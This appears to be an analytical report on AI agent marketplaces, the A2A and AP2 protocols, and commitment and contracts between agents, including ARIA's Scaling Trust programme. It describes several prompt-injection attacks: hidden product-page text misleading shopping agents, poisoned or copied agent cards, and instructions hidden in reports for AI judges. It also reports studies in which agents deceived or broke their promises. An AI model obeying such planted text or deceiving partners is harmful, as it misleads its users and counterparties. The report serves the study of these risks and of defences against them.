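An auction can be perfectly efficient and still allocate a harmful task. If a user offers $5 for messages that trick pensioners into revealing their passwords, such an auction gives the job to the agent that can write them most convincingly at the lowest cost. Trivedi and colleagues make no claim about safety, and the welfare measure includes the value to the bidders and the platform's revenue but not the pensioners' losses.

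Competition can also weaken the protection from refusals. Suppose each of 20 agents refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, independently of the others. At least one will accept 64% of the time, and the auction will then assign the request to an agent that accepts. Agents built on the same model would tend to refuse together, which lowers this figure, but an open market would also attract agents whose owners have removed their safeguards.

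If the platform could estimate the harm, a fee equal to it would make such jobs unprofitable. The platform could also screen requests before accepting bids, which is when Trivedi and colleagues suggest filtering out weak models. Screening is harder when agents resell partly finished work. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), an agent buys a task in its current state, works on it and auctions the result to the next agent. The task's value to the agent is the revenue it expects later minus its running costs. Each agent might see only a harmless step of a harmful job, so the platform would have to screen the whole chain of sales.

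## Agent2Agent and the Agent Payments Protocol

To trade with an agent, other agents must be able to find it, send it work and pay it. A single firm can connect its own agents with private software, but agents from different firms need shared protocols. Google started two. Agent2Agent (A2A) specifies how one agent hands work to another, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies how an agent proves that its user authorised a purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead connects an agent to tools and data.

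### Versions, governance and adoption

Google released A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The project froze version 1.0, its first stable specification, on 12 March 2026. In August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP.

AP2 is newer and less settled than A2A. Google announced it in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, the same day. Version 0.2 lets agents buy things while the user is away. It also replaced the earlier mandate formats, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 payments, so descriptions of AP2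 from 2025 are partly out of date.

More than 150 organisations support A2A, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) takes its most concrete example from mobile phones. Huawei's assistant, Celia, uses A2A to communicate with agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat so that people can start messages and calls through an assistant.

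But a count of supporters does not show how often agents of different firms work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, suggests that this is still uncommon. The researchers consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations rarely design their agents to coordinate. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents from different business functions through explicit protocols. They may have missed some users of A2A, but fewer organisations seem to use the protocol than have access to it.

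### How agents share work through A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains the protocol through four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact.

An agent card is a file at a fixed location on the provider's web domain. It names the agent and its provider, describes the agent's skills, and lists the addresses where clients can send work and the ways they can authenticate. Anyone should be able to read the card, but sending work to those addresses normally requires authentication. There is no standard registry of cards, so a client must already know the domain or find it in a catalogue.

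A message carries text, files or structured data. The receiving agent can answer it directly or open a task, which has an identifier and a state. The state starts as "submitted" and then changes to "working". The task can pause if the agent needs more information or authorisation, and it ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". A finished task accepts no further messages, so a client that wants a change must start a new task. The result of a task, such as a report or an order confirmation, is called an artifact.

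Neither agent sees the other's model, memory, tools or plans. Rival firms would probably not connect their agents without this privacy, but it means a client can judge the other agent only by its card and its answers. The card describes skills in free text with tags and examples, and the client usually has to rely on its language model to judge whether they fit the job. Ghumare compares the examples to product copy. Sellers can exaggerate in these descriptions, as they could in *Toolflation*.

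### How AP2 ties a payment to an instruction

AP2 relies on digital signatures and hashes. The holder of a private key can sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that text. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Changing a single character of the document changes the hash, so a signed payment that contains the hash of a shopping basket is valid only for that basket.

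AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may play several of them:

- The shopping agent finds the product and arranges the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the basket and its price.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, releases the payment details.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the money.
- The trusted surface is a screen on which the user reviews and approves what the agent may do. It must run on ordinary, predictable code without a language model.

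The user approves a purchase through two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain goods, and the payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, they approve the final basket, which produces closed mandates. Otherwise, the user signs open mandates, which contain constraints instead of a final basket, and the agent closes them later with its own key.

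The available constraints cover the items, merchants, payment methods, amount, date, number of repeat purchases and total budget. Ordinary code must check these constraints, even if the merchant otherwise uses an AI agent. A verifier that does not recognise a constraint must treat the mandate as failing, so a merchant cannot ignore a limit by claiming not to understand it.

### One purchase, message by message

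AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent with a $200 limit buys limited-edition trainers for $199. Suppose the buyer's agent and the shop's agent come from different companies. AP2 extends A2A, so A2A messages can carry AP2's mandates between them.

1. Dana asks her agent to buy one pair in size 9 and goes out. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for these trainers from this shop, and an open payment mandate for at most $200. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour. A trusted surface shows them to Dana and obtains a signature once she approves. The signature proves that a trusted party recorded her approval of these limits. It does not prove that she read them carefully.
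2. The agent fetches the shop's card and checks its signature. This proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this card, but not that the holder is honest.
3. The agent authenticates itself and sends a message asking for the trainers. The shop's agent opens a task, pauses it to ask for a delivery address, and resumes when the answer arrives. Authentication shows which account sent the request, but not whether Dana wants the trainers.
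4. The shop returns a signed basket with one pair at $199, standard shipping and 30-day returns. The signature proves that the shop offered these terms. The trainers could still be counterfeit, or cheaper elsewhere.
5. Dana's agent puts the basket's hash into both mandates and closes them with its own signature. This proves that the holder of the agent's key chose this basket. It does not show whether the agent chose well, or whether hidden text on a product page misled it.
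6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks the signatures, the payee and the limit, then releases a payment credential for this basket only. These checks prove that Dana's mandate covers a payment of $199 to this shop. The credential provider sees the hash but not the goods, so it cannot tell whether they are what Dana wanted.
7. The agent sends the checkout mandate and the payment credential to the shop. The shop checks that the goods satisfy the mandate and that the hash matches its latest basket. Its processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase and takes the money.
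8. The processor and the shop issue signed receipts, and the shop's agent marks the task as completed. The receipts prove that both accepted the transaction, but not that the trainers will arrive.

The proof in step 1 depends on who signs. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, Dana holds a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a payment card credential, and merchants trust the issuer to ensure that she consents. In the other, merchants trust the company that provides her agent, and this company signs after she approves. The second is simpler, and the documentation uses it in the trainers example. But the provider is vouching for its own customer's consent, and a merchant has to decide whether to trust each provider.

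### Purchases that are authorised but bad

AP2 is meant to limit the damage agents can cause, and it does not rely on signatures to keep them from making mistakes. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and therefore counts every agent as a potential attacker.

Suppose Dana had allowed a second shop, which sells the same trainers for $150, and hidden text at the first shop led her agent to ignore the second. The purchase would pass every check, but Dana would overpay by $49. Her mandate only guarantees that a single purchase cannot cost more than $200.

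A narrower mandate makes such errors less likely, but it also limits what the agent can do. Dana can list acceptable trainers by product number, but a request for "a good waterproof jacket" can't be specified that way. If a request is too vague for a merchant to be sure of meeting it, the merchant can require the user to come back and confirm. This is a sensible safeguard, but users delegate partly to avoid such interruptions, and the merchant decides when they happen.

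The limit also depends on nobody using the mandate twice. If Dana's agent signed three baskets under the same mandate and all three went through, she would pay $597. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. But the specification puts part of this duty on the component that contains the language model, which it also classes as a potential attacker. Credential providers, card networks and processors can stop the second payment by keeping a record of used mandates. The specification allows them to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it. Requiring at least one of them to do so would make the limit much more dependable.

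In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to reconstruct what the user approved and what the shop sold. The protocol leaves payment networks to decide who pays. The mandates and receipts could work against Dana, because they show that she authorised up to $200 for these trainers but not the hidden text that misled her agent. The agents' A2A messages and the pages her agent read would be more informative, but her agent's provider would need to keep them, and it may not want to keep evidence of its agent's mistake.

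### Security analyses by class of weakness

The agent card has attracted particular attention because a client uses it to decide where to send work and may put its text into a language model's prompt. Ghumare summarises two analyses of A2A in the second part of his guide. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ranked forged cards and weak server identity among the main threats. The security company Palo Alto Networks described "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, and "context poisoning", in which a card contains instructions aimed at the client's model.

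The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which predates AP2 version 0.2, warns of forged mandates and of attackers coercing agents into buying. It recommends keeping keys in secure hardware. The table combines these analyses with the protocols' own security rules.

| Weakness | Example of an attack | Fix in the current version | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
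| Forged identity | A copied card sends work to the attacker's address | Signed agent cards | Clients must check signatures and decide whose keys to trust |
| Malicious text | A card or product page contains instructions to the model | Signed cards stop outsiders from changing the text; AP2 limits the payment | A dishonest seller can sign its own malicious card |
| Leaked access | An agent in a chain reads a password meant for another agent | Passwords should travel outside the chain | Developers may not follow the advice |
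| Guessed tasks | An outsider tries task identifiers until one works | Servers check access to every task and do not reveal which tasks exist | A faulty access check still exposes the task |
| Misdirected notifications | A client makes an agent send requests into a private network | Agents should refuse private network addresses | This is a recommendation, not a requirement |
| Stolen mandate | An attacker uses a payment mandate for another basket | The mandate contains the basket's hash, and an open one works only with the agent's key | An attacker may steal the key too |

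A valid signature on a card can fail verification if the same information appears in a different order, because the order changes the hash. A2A introduced signatures in version 0.3, in July 2025, but did not specify exactly how to arrange a card before signing it until version 1.0. Clients can still skip the signature check, and Ghumare recommends making that check the first security improvement.

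Secure hardware has a similar limit. It can prevent an attacker from copying a key, but a misled agent with permission to use the key can still use the hardware to sign a bad purchase. AP2 therefore forbids agents from using the provider's signing key without the trusted surface. However, an agent needs its own key to close mandates, so the constraints are the main protection in that case.

Lists of possible attacks help designers, but they do not show how often the attacks succeed. Magentic Marketplace found that models differ greatly in their resistance to prompt injection, and the same is probably true of agents that read A2A cards.

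### Identifying, revoking and delegating to agents

The provider's name on an A2A card is self-reported, even when the card is signed, and control of a web domain does not prove that a firm is reputable or even legally registered. In "Infrastructure for AI Agents" (2025), Chan and colleagues propose tying agents to existing legal identities, so that a person or company is answerable for what an agent does. They see this as one part of a wider infrastructure for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions, and detecting and repairing harm.

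AP2 partly does this for buyers, because a bank or wallet usually knows its account holders. An agent that only sends A2A messages may have no such link. If it reserves every table in town without paying, the restaurants might know its key and domain but not its owner. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft extension of a common authorisation standard, would add information about an agent's identity, task, limits and chain of delegation. It was a work in progress with an expiry date of 6 August 2026, so developers cannot yet treat it as settled.

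Revocation (withdrawing an identity or permission) is harder for agents than for people. If a provider runs 1,000 copies of an agent with one key and one copy misbehaves, revoking the key stops all 1,000. Giving each copy its own key solves this problem, but an agent can still escape a bad record by taking a new identity (whitewashing), and a provider can still switch to a cheaper model under the same key. In its 2026 funding call, Schmidt Sciences therefore asks for identifiers and revocation procedures that still work when someone copies, modifies or merges agents.

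AP2 relies heavily on expiry. It recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task requires, and an hour is enough for Dana's trainers. But the documentation also describes an agent that waits for a pair of shoes to drop below $100, which might take months. Anyone who stole the agent's key during that time could use the mandate until it expired. The core specification does not define a message for cancelling an open mandate early, which would help users with long-running tasks.

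Delegation raises the further problem of what happens when an agent hires another agent. A safe rule is that permissions can only narrow along the chain. If Dana allows her agent to spend $200 at two shops, it could allow a helper to spend $150 at one of them, but not $250 at either. Narrowing each permission separately is not enough, because two helpers with $200 each could spend $400 together. If the original limit is *L* and the helpers' limits are *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on, the chain is safe only if

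*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … ≤ *L*

or if someone keeps a shared record of what all the helpers have spent.

AP2 already applies the narrowing rule when an agent closes an open mandate, because the basket must satisfy every constraint, but version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. A2A lets agents pass work along a chain, and a helper that needs more authority can pause its task and pass the request back up. Pausing does not grant permission, and permission for one step does not automatically extend to later ones. Neither protocol yet specifies how a helper proves that it may spend part of Dana's $200.

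### The privacy cost

A permanent identifier tied to a legal name would help victims find an agent's owner, but it would also let sellers combine a person's purchases into a profile. AP2 uses selective disclosure to reduce how much each party learns. The signed mandate contains hashes of certain details, and the agent reveals only the details that a verifier needs. If Dana allows five shops, the shop that gets the order does not have to see the names of the other four.

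A hash alone would not hide those names, because the shop could hash its likely competitors' details and look for a match. AP2 therefore adds random data before hashing, and the trusted surface may add decoys so the shop cannot count the hidden entries.

Dana's price limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, so the shop does not learn from the checkout mandate that she would pay $200. This helps protect her in bargaining, but a shop that acts as its own payment processor may still see the limit. Dana's agent might also reveal it, as several models did with their users' budgets in the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues studied.

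The agent's public key can also identify a returning customer. A new key for every purchase would prevent this but make it harder for honest agents to build a reputation. One compromise is for a trusted organisation to know the legal owner and disclose the name only in a serious dispute, but this creates a database that could leak. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a statement is true, such as that an agent has a registered owner, without revealing anything else. Schmidt Sciences' call includes such techniques. A zero-knowledge proof helps little after fraud, however, unless someone can still recover the owner's name.

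### Control across organisational boundaries

The Gradient Institute's report helps explain what these protocols can and cannot govern. It sorts deployments by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as those of a marketplace.
- In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure that has no central authority.

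If Dana's agent belonged to the shop, the shop could inspect it, change it or turn it off. In a marketplace, the operator could suspend it. If it arrives from the open internet, the shop can refuse its requests but cannot control the agent itself. Her agent's provider could stop the agent, and her bank could block the payment, but neither can correct the shop's misleading description. The report's main conclusion is that organisations lose the ability to apply controls themselves as the agents they deploy cross these boundaries.

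AP2 brings some of the order of a marketplace to open environments, because everyone who handles a payment applies the same checks. A2A standardizes how agents communicate but does not define which conduct is acceptable. A firm that adopts both still has to decide which agents to trust and what to do when something goes wrong.

Finding the cause is also harder when each firm holds only part of the evidence. Dana's provider has her agent's logs, the shop has its own logs, and the bank has the payment mandate. A2A's task identifiers could help investigators match these records if the firms kept the records and agreed to share them. But the Gradient Institute warns that some harmful outcomes have no single point of failure, in which case even complete records would not identify one responsible agent.

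Individual mandates also do not prevent many copies of the same agent from making the same mistake. If one product description misleads 10,000 copies of Dana's agent and each overpays by $49, the customers lose $490,000, even though every purchase is within its mandate's limit. The agent's provider or a card network might notice the sudden rise in sales, but each customer would see only one slightly expensive pair of trainers. Mandates therefore need to be paired with monitoring across many purchases, as in the DeepMind proposal.

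### Strengthening protocols or replacing them

A2A's short history partly supports the funding call's preference for strengthening established protocols over trying to replace them. The maintainers managed to introduce version 1.0 even though it changed the data format enough to break software written for version 0.3. They also specified how to check signatures and, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, removed two outdated login methods. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes the project's technical meetings, where outside researchers can argue for further changes.

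Improvements to the protocol spread slowly. The JavaScript software for version 1.0 became generally available four months after the specification. Servers can support the old version alongside the new one to keep older clients working, and they treat a request without a version number as version 0.3. This eases the transition but can also keep old weaknesses in use. Requiring a signature on every card would be safer, but it would cut off agents whose owners have not added one.

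People who would rather replace A2A with a new protocol can point to weaknesses in its basic design. A2A invites agents to describe themselves in free text, and language models cannot reliably distinguish descriptions from instructions. A new protocol could restrict descriptions to fixed categories and numbers, which would leave much less room for hidden instructions but make new or unusual services difficult to describe. The protocol could also require proof of which model an agent runs or who delegated its authority, though firms that now rely on secrecy might refuse to join.

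AP2 is an intermediate solution that adds a stricter layer for payments and leaves the rest of A2A unchanged. For purchases, this seems better than replacing A2A, because merchants and banks can require mandates without waiting for every agent to change its protocol. But AP2 does not address harmful tasks that involve no payment, such as one agent persuading another to reveal confidential files. If changes to A2A cannot reduce such attacks, the case for a new protocol is stronger. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same tasks under the present A2A, a version with mandatory security checks, and a more restrictive design. They could then compare how many attacks succeed and how much useful work the agents complete.

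## Agreements that agents can enforce, and ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

A signed mandate limits what an agent may spend, but it does not make agents keep their promises to each other. Suppose two delivery firms' agents agree to carry each other's parcels on their rounds. Each can cooperate by carrying the other's parcels or defect by leaving them at the depot. The table shows the firms' profits, with the first firm's profit first.

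| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 5 instead of 3 by defecting if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both agents therefore defect and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate changes nothing, because each agent still earns more by breaking the promise. Economists call this the commitment problem. People often solve it with reputation or courts, but an owner can delete an agent and start another, so the agent may have no reputation to lose. A conditional commitment, which is a binding promise to cooperate if the other side does too, would leave each agent with a choice between earning 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection.

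### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how software could make such a commitment. Each side submits a program to decide for it, and each program receives the other's text before it acts. The simplest useful program cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both sides submit this program, both earn 3. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program defects, and the side that switched earns at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

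*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the two sides still have to choose it.

Exact matching is also fragile. If one firm renames a variable or adds a comment, the texts differ and both programs defect, even though their logic is the same. Two firms would have to agree on every character in advance and install every update at the same moment.

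A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this problem. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The other program's exact wording doesn't matter, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

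The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot plays a copy of itself, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the copies cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. The reason is related to Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The proof system can establish this conditional from the code, so it can also prove P. The copies find that proof and cooperate.

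A program can also simulate the other program and copy its move, but if both do this, the simulations never end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If both programs do this, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and every level above copies it. Against this program, a program that always defects earns 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.20.

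These constructions work for programs designed to be analysed. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

### Language models as readers and writers

Language models can understand much messier code, although they sometimes misread it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one.

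A simple calculation suggests that this is accurate enough for cooperation to pay. Suppose each side cooperates whenever it reads the other program as cooperative, and each reading is correct with probability *q*, independently of the other. Two such programs earn an average of

1 + 3*q* − *q*²

each, while a program that always defects earns 5 − 4*q* against one of them. Conditional cooperation pays more if *q* is above about 63%. At 88%, it earns 2.87 and defection earns 1.48. But nobody wrote the 239 test programs to fool a language model. A firm that wanted to cheat would write code that looks cooperative, and the accuracy might then be much lower.

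Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the open model Kimi K2 write programs for two games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Over ten rounds, the agents rewrote their programs after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where that helped.

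The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the non-deceptive ones lost only moderately to the others. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with non-deceptive agents and one with deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than the set-up suggests. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Since each match lasted ten moves, tit for tat could punish a defector without reading any code.

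In Glass's game, players publish documents describing how they decide, written in prose instead of code. One player then either splits 60 points equally with another or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and applied the deciding player's rule. Among nine strategies, the winner shared only with players who would share with it, and the strategy that always took everything came last. The payoffs favoured this result because each extra point was worth less than the last, so exploiting a partner who shares raised a player's total by only 10%, compared with 67% in the prisoner's dilemma above.

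Two strategies designed to support cooperation did not share with each other. One punished anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who took from the generous. Agents can read each other correctly and still fail to cooperate because they disagree about whom to punish. When two players each share only if the other would, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules. Claude chose sharing, though the documents did not require it.

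### Unreadable weights and private limits

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a short program. If the weights were published, a trading partner would learn little from them, and the owner would have given away a valuable product. Publishing the agent's instructions would reveal information the buyer needs to keep private, such as its willingness to pay up to $80.

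The model can address this by writing a short program and letting it make the decision, as the Kimi agents did. The partner then needs to understand only that program. This suits a decision such as whether to carry parcels, but a short program may not cover a negotiation in which new issues keep arising.

Another approach is to use partial information. A firm might know only which company made the other agent, or how that agent answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent may have submitted. In their experiments with formal programs, more transparency increased both the cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs spread. An agent therefore does not need to reveal everything to cooperate, though every detail it withholds may make cooperation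 harder.

Secure hardware could let agents inspect each other without exposing secrets to their owners. Both agents would run in a sealed part of a chip, which certifies what code it is running and lets out only the final decisions. This would keep an $80 price limit secret, but it would not make the models' weights interpretable. The certificate identifies the model that made a decision, but it can't be used to predict how that model will behave next time.

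### Contracts that change the payoffs

Agents don't need to read each other's code if someone can enforce a payment between them. For example, the two delivery agents could sign a contract under which an agent that defects while the other cooperates must pay the cooperating agent 2.5.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| First defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

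Each agent now gets a higher payoff by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect, and neither agent pays when both cooperate.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, extended this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Their agents could voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward that depended on what happened in the game. The researchers proved that, if everyone observes the full state of the game and the available contracts are varied enough, total reward is highest in every equilibrium where each agent's plan remains its best choice at every stage. Learning agents struggled in practice to find these outcomes, so the researchers developed a training method that led to high total rewards in several social dilemmas. But because the theorem requires full observation, it does not cover cases where a seller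 hides a product's quality, which is when a contract is most needed.

Contracts could instead require particular actions. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues for payments because a contract about actions may have to specify what every party must do in every situation. Language models can design simple payment contracts themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), the benchmark where contracts and mediation worked best, each agent proposed a payment for every possible action, and the group chose a contract by approval vote.

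A contract loses much of its force if one party can reopen it. Suppose a supplier can make a part for $40. The part is worth $50 to a buyer, or $100 if the supplier first spends $20 adapting it to the buyer's machine. Their contract gives the buyer an option to purchase the adapted part for $80, so each side would gain $20. But once the supplier has spent the $20, the buyer can refuse to use the option and offer $55 instead. The supplier is better off accepting than keeping the part, but it ends up $5 worse off than if it had never started. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

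*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested such options in a one-shot game. A renegotiable option had encouraged investment in an earlier experiment with people, but it failed to protect the investment between two language-model agents. An option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game, provided the price was above both the production cost and the unadapted value but below the adapted value. The $80 price meets those conditions. However, ruling out renegotiation also prevents the parties from correcting a contract that turns out to be a mistake.

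### Contracts in code and contracts in words

Without outside enforcement, language models often break their agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents violated contracts when it was convenient. Telling agents not to cheat reduced violations but often made the contracts substantially less valuable.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of enforcing an agreement. In its game, two agents cross a board of red and blue tiles, paying a chip of the matching colour for each tile. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Six models, each playing against itself, broke an average of 32% of these promises when payment was due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude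 Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

In one version with contracts, a language model turned the negotiated terms into structured data, both agents approved the result, and ordinary code made the payments. In another, the agreement stayed in plain language, and a judge model reread the whole negotiation on every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. The table shows how often both agents reached their goal on boards where neither could do so alone.

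| Agreement | Both agents finished |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract run by code | 79% |
| Contract read by an AI judge | 46% |

Wyse and colleagues report that the judge, a larger Qwen model, was highly accurate, so its errors do not explain the poor result. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of tiles, and on average neither covered quite enough. Agents with a plain-language contract were more likely to think it was sufficient, and they made fewer of the extra trades they needed. Translating the terms into data may have made the gaps easier to notice.

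On boards where only one agent needed help, the code-run contract raised that agent's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger agent's. A self-interested agent in the stronger position would therefore have little reason to sign. The experiment used older models and mostly one run per board, so the large gap between 79% and 46% is stronger evidence than the smaller differences.

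The contracts in this game relied on the researchers' server. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain. It can hold money and release it under fixed conditions without a bank or court. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes smart contracts that register agents, assign them tasks, log their actions and update their reputations.

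ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project in which Samuele Marro's team had agents negotiate agreements and write them as smart contracts. Marro says this creates enforcement systems that "cannot be undermined". That is too strong. Neither party can simply refuse to pay, but someone can exploit a flaw in the contract's code. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million of cryptocurrency this way from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, even though the program executed exactly as written. ARIA's article gives no figures for how often the agents' contracts worked.

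A smart contract can check that a payment has arrived or that a file has the right hash, but it cannot determine whether a report is "thorough" or a room is "clean". An AI judge could decide and tell the contract whether to pay. Glass's experiment gives some idea of how consistent such judges are. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of its 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal, and vague contracts would produce many more borderline cases.

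A judge also has to read evidence from parties who want to influence it. A contractor could hide an instruction to approve the work inside the report, as sellers did in Magentic Marketplace. One defence is to use several judges. If each is wrong in 4% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong in about 0.5%. But the same hidden text might fool all three, especially if they run on related models. The parties could also have ordinary code check everything measurable and delay the payment long enough for a person to hear an appeal. These steps would make a $10,000 job safer, but a human appeal costs more than a two-cent job is worth.

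### What Scaling Trust plans to build

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme aims to make such agreements practical. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes infrastructure that would let agents enter into contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". ARIA uses "contract" broadly enough to include a security protocol between two agents. The programme has a budget of nearly £50 million, according to its web page.

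The thesis starts from transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Nobody would draft a contract over two pence of pollution, so a city either bans vans from a street or allows the pollution. If agents could negotiate almost for free, a van's agent might pay the residents' agents each time the van drove through. In another example, a borrower shows a lender their financial history and later gets proof that the lender has deleted it.

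ARIA considers two kinds of tools for doing this without a trusted middleman. The first, programmable cryptography, includes computing on encrypted data and proving that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. It offers strong protection but is still too slow for many uses. The second, secure hardware, is already practical, but its guarantees are weaker because an attacker might break into the chip. ARIA therefore suggests using hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography for high-stakes agreements that need little computation or can tolerate the delay.

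The work has three tracks: tools, fundamental research and a test environment called the Arena. The tools cover four steps:

- turning a user's vague wishes into a precise security policy;
- negotiating a shared policy with the other agent;
- designing and running a protocol that enforces it;
- reporting to the user what happened, with evidence.

ARIA expects to concentrate on the second and third steps. The research track covers mathematical definitions of AI security, ways to verify physical facts such as a sensor reading, and the theory of agents that design their own security protocols. The first version of the thesis, from November 2025, also included AI game theory as a core area. The February 2026 version dropped it as a separate area, but research on credible commitments and on agents that can simulate each other continues part of that work.

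A central assumption is that researchers can work on coordination separately from alignment and intelligence, and make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for security, since a cryptographic proof holds regardless of who produced it, but less plausible for the user's welfare. The Project Deal agent that bought its user a second, identical snowboard would have done more harm if it had signed an irreversible contract for a car. Reliable enforcement makes it more important that the agent understands its user, which is the first step in the list but not one of the two ARIA expects to concentrate on.

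### The Arena and its timetable

The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others, known as red teams, will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. The prize pool is several million pounds. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design.

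Under the February thesis, each agent receives a task and a security policy, such as a list of data it must not reveal. ARIA scores the agent mainly on how well it completes the task and follows the policy, with cost and performance across different challenges as secondary measures. Including paid attackers is a major advantage over tests in which every agent is only selfish, because security failures often appear only when someone looks for them. Using real products should also make the results more likely to apply outside the tests.

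However, neither main score measures harm to outsiders. Two agents that agree to overcharge every customer could complete their tasks, leak nothing and score well. ARIA could address this by including customers in the challenges and subtracting their losses from the agents' scores. ARIA plans an oversight board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to rule on changes to the challenges.

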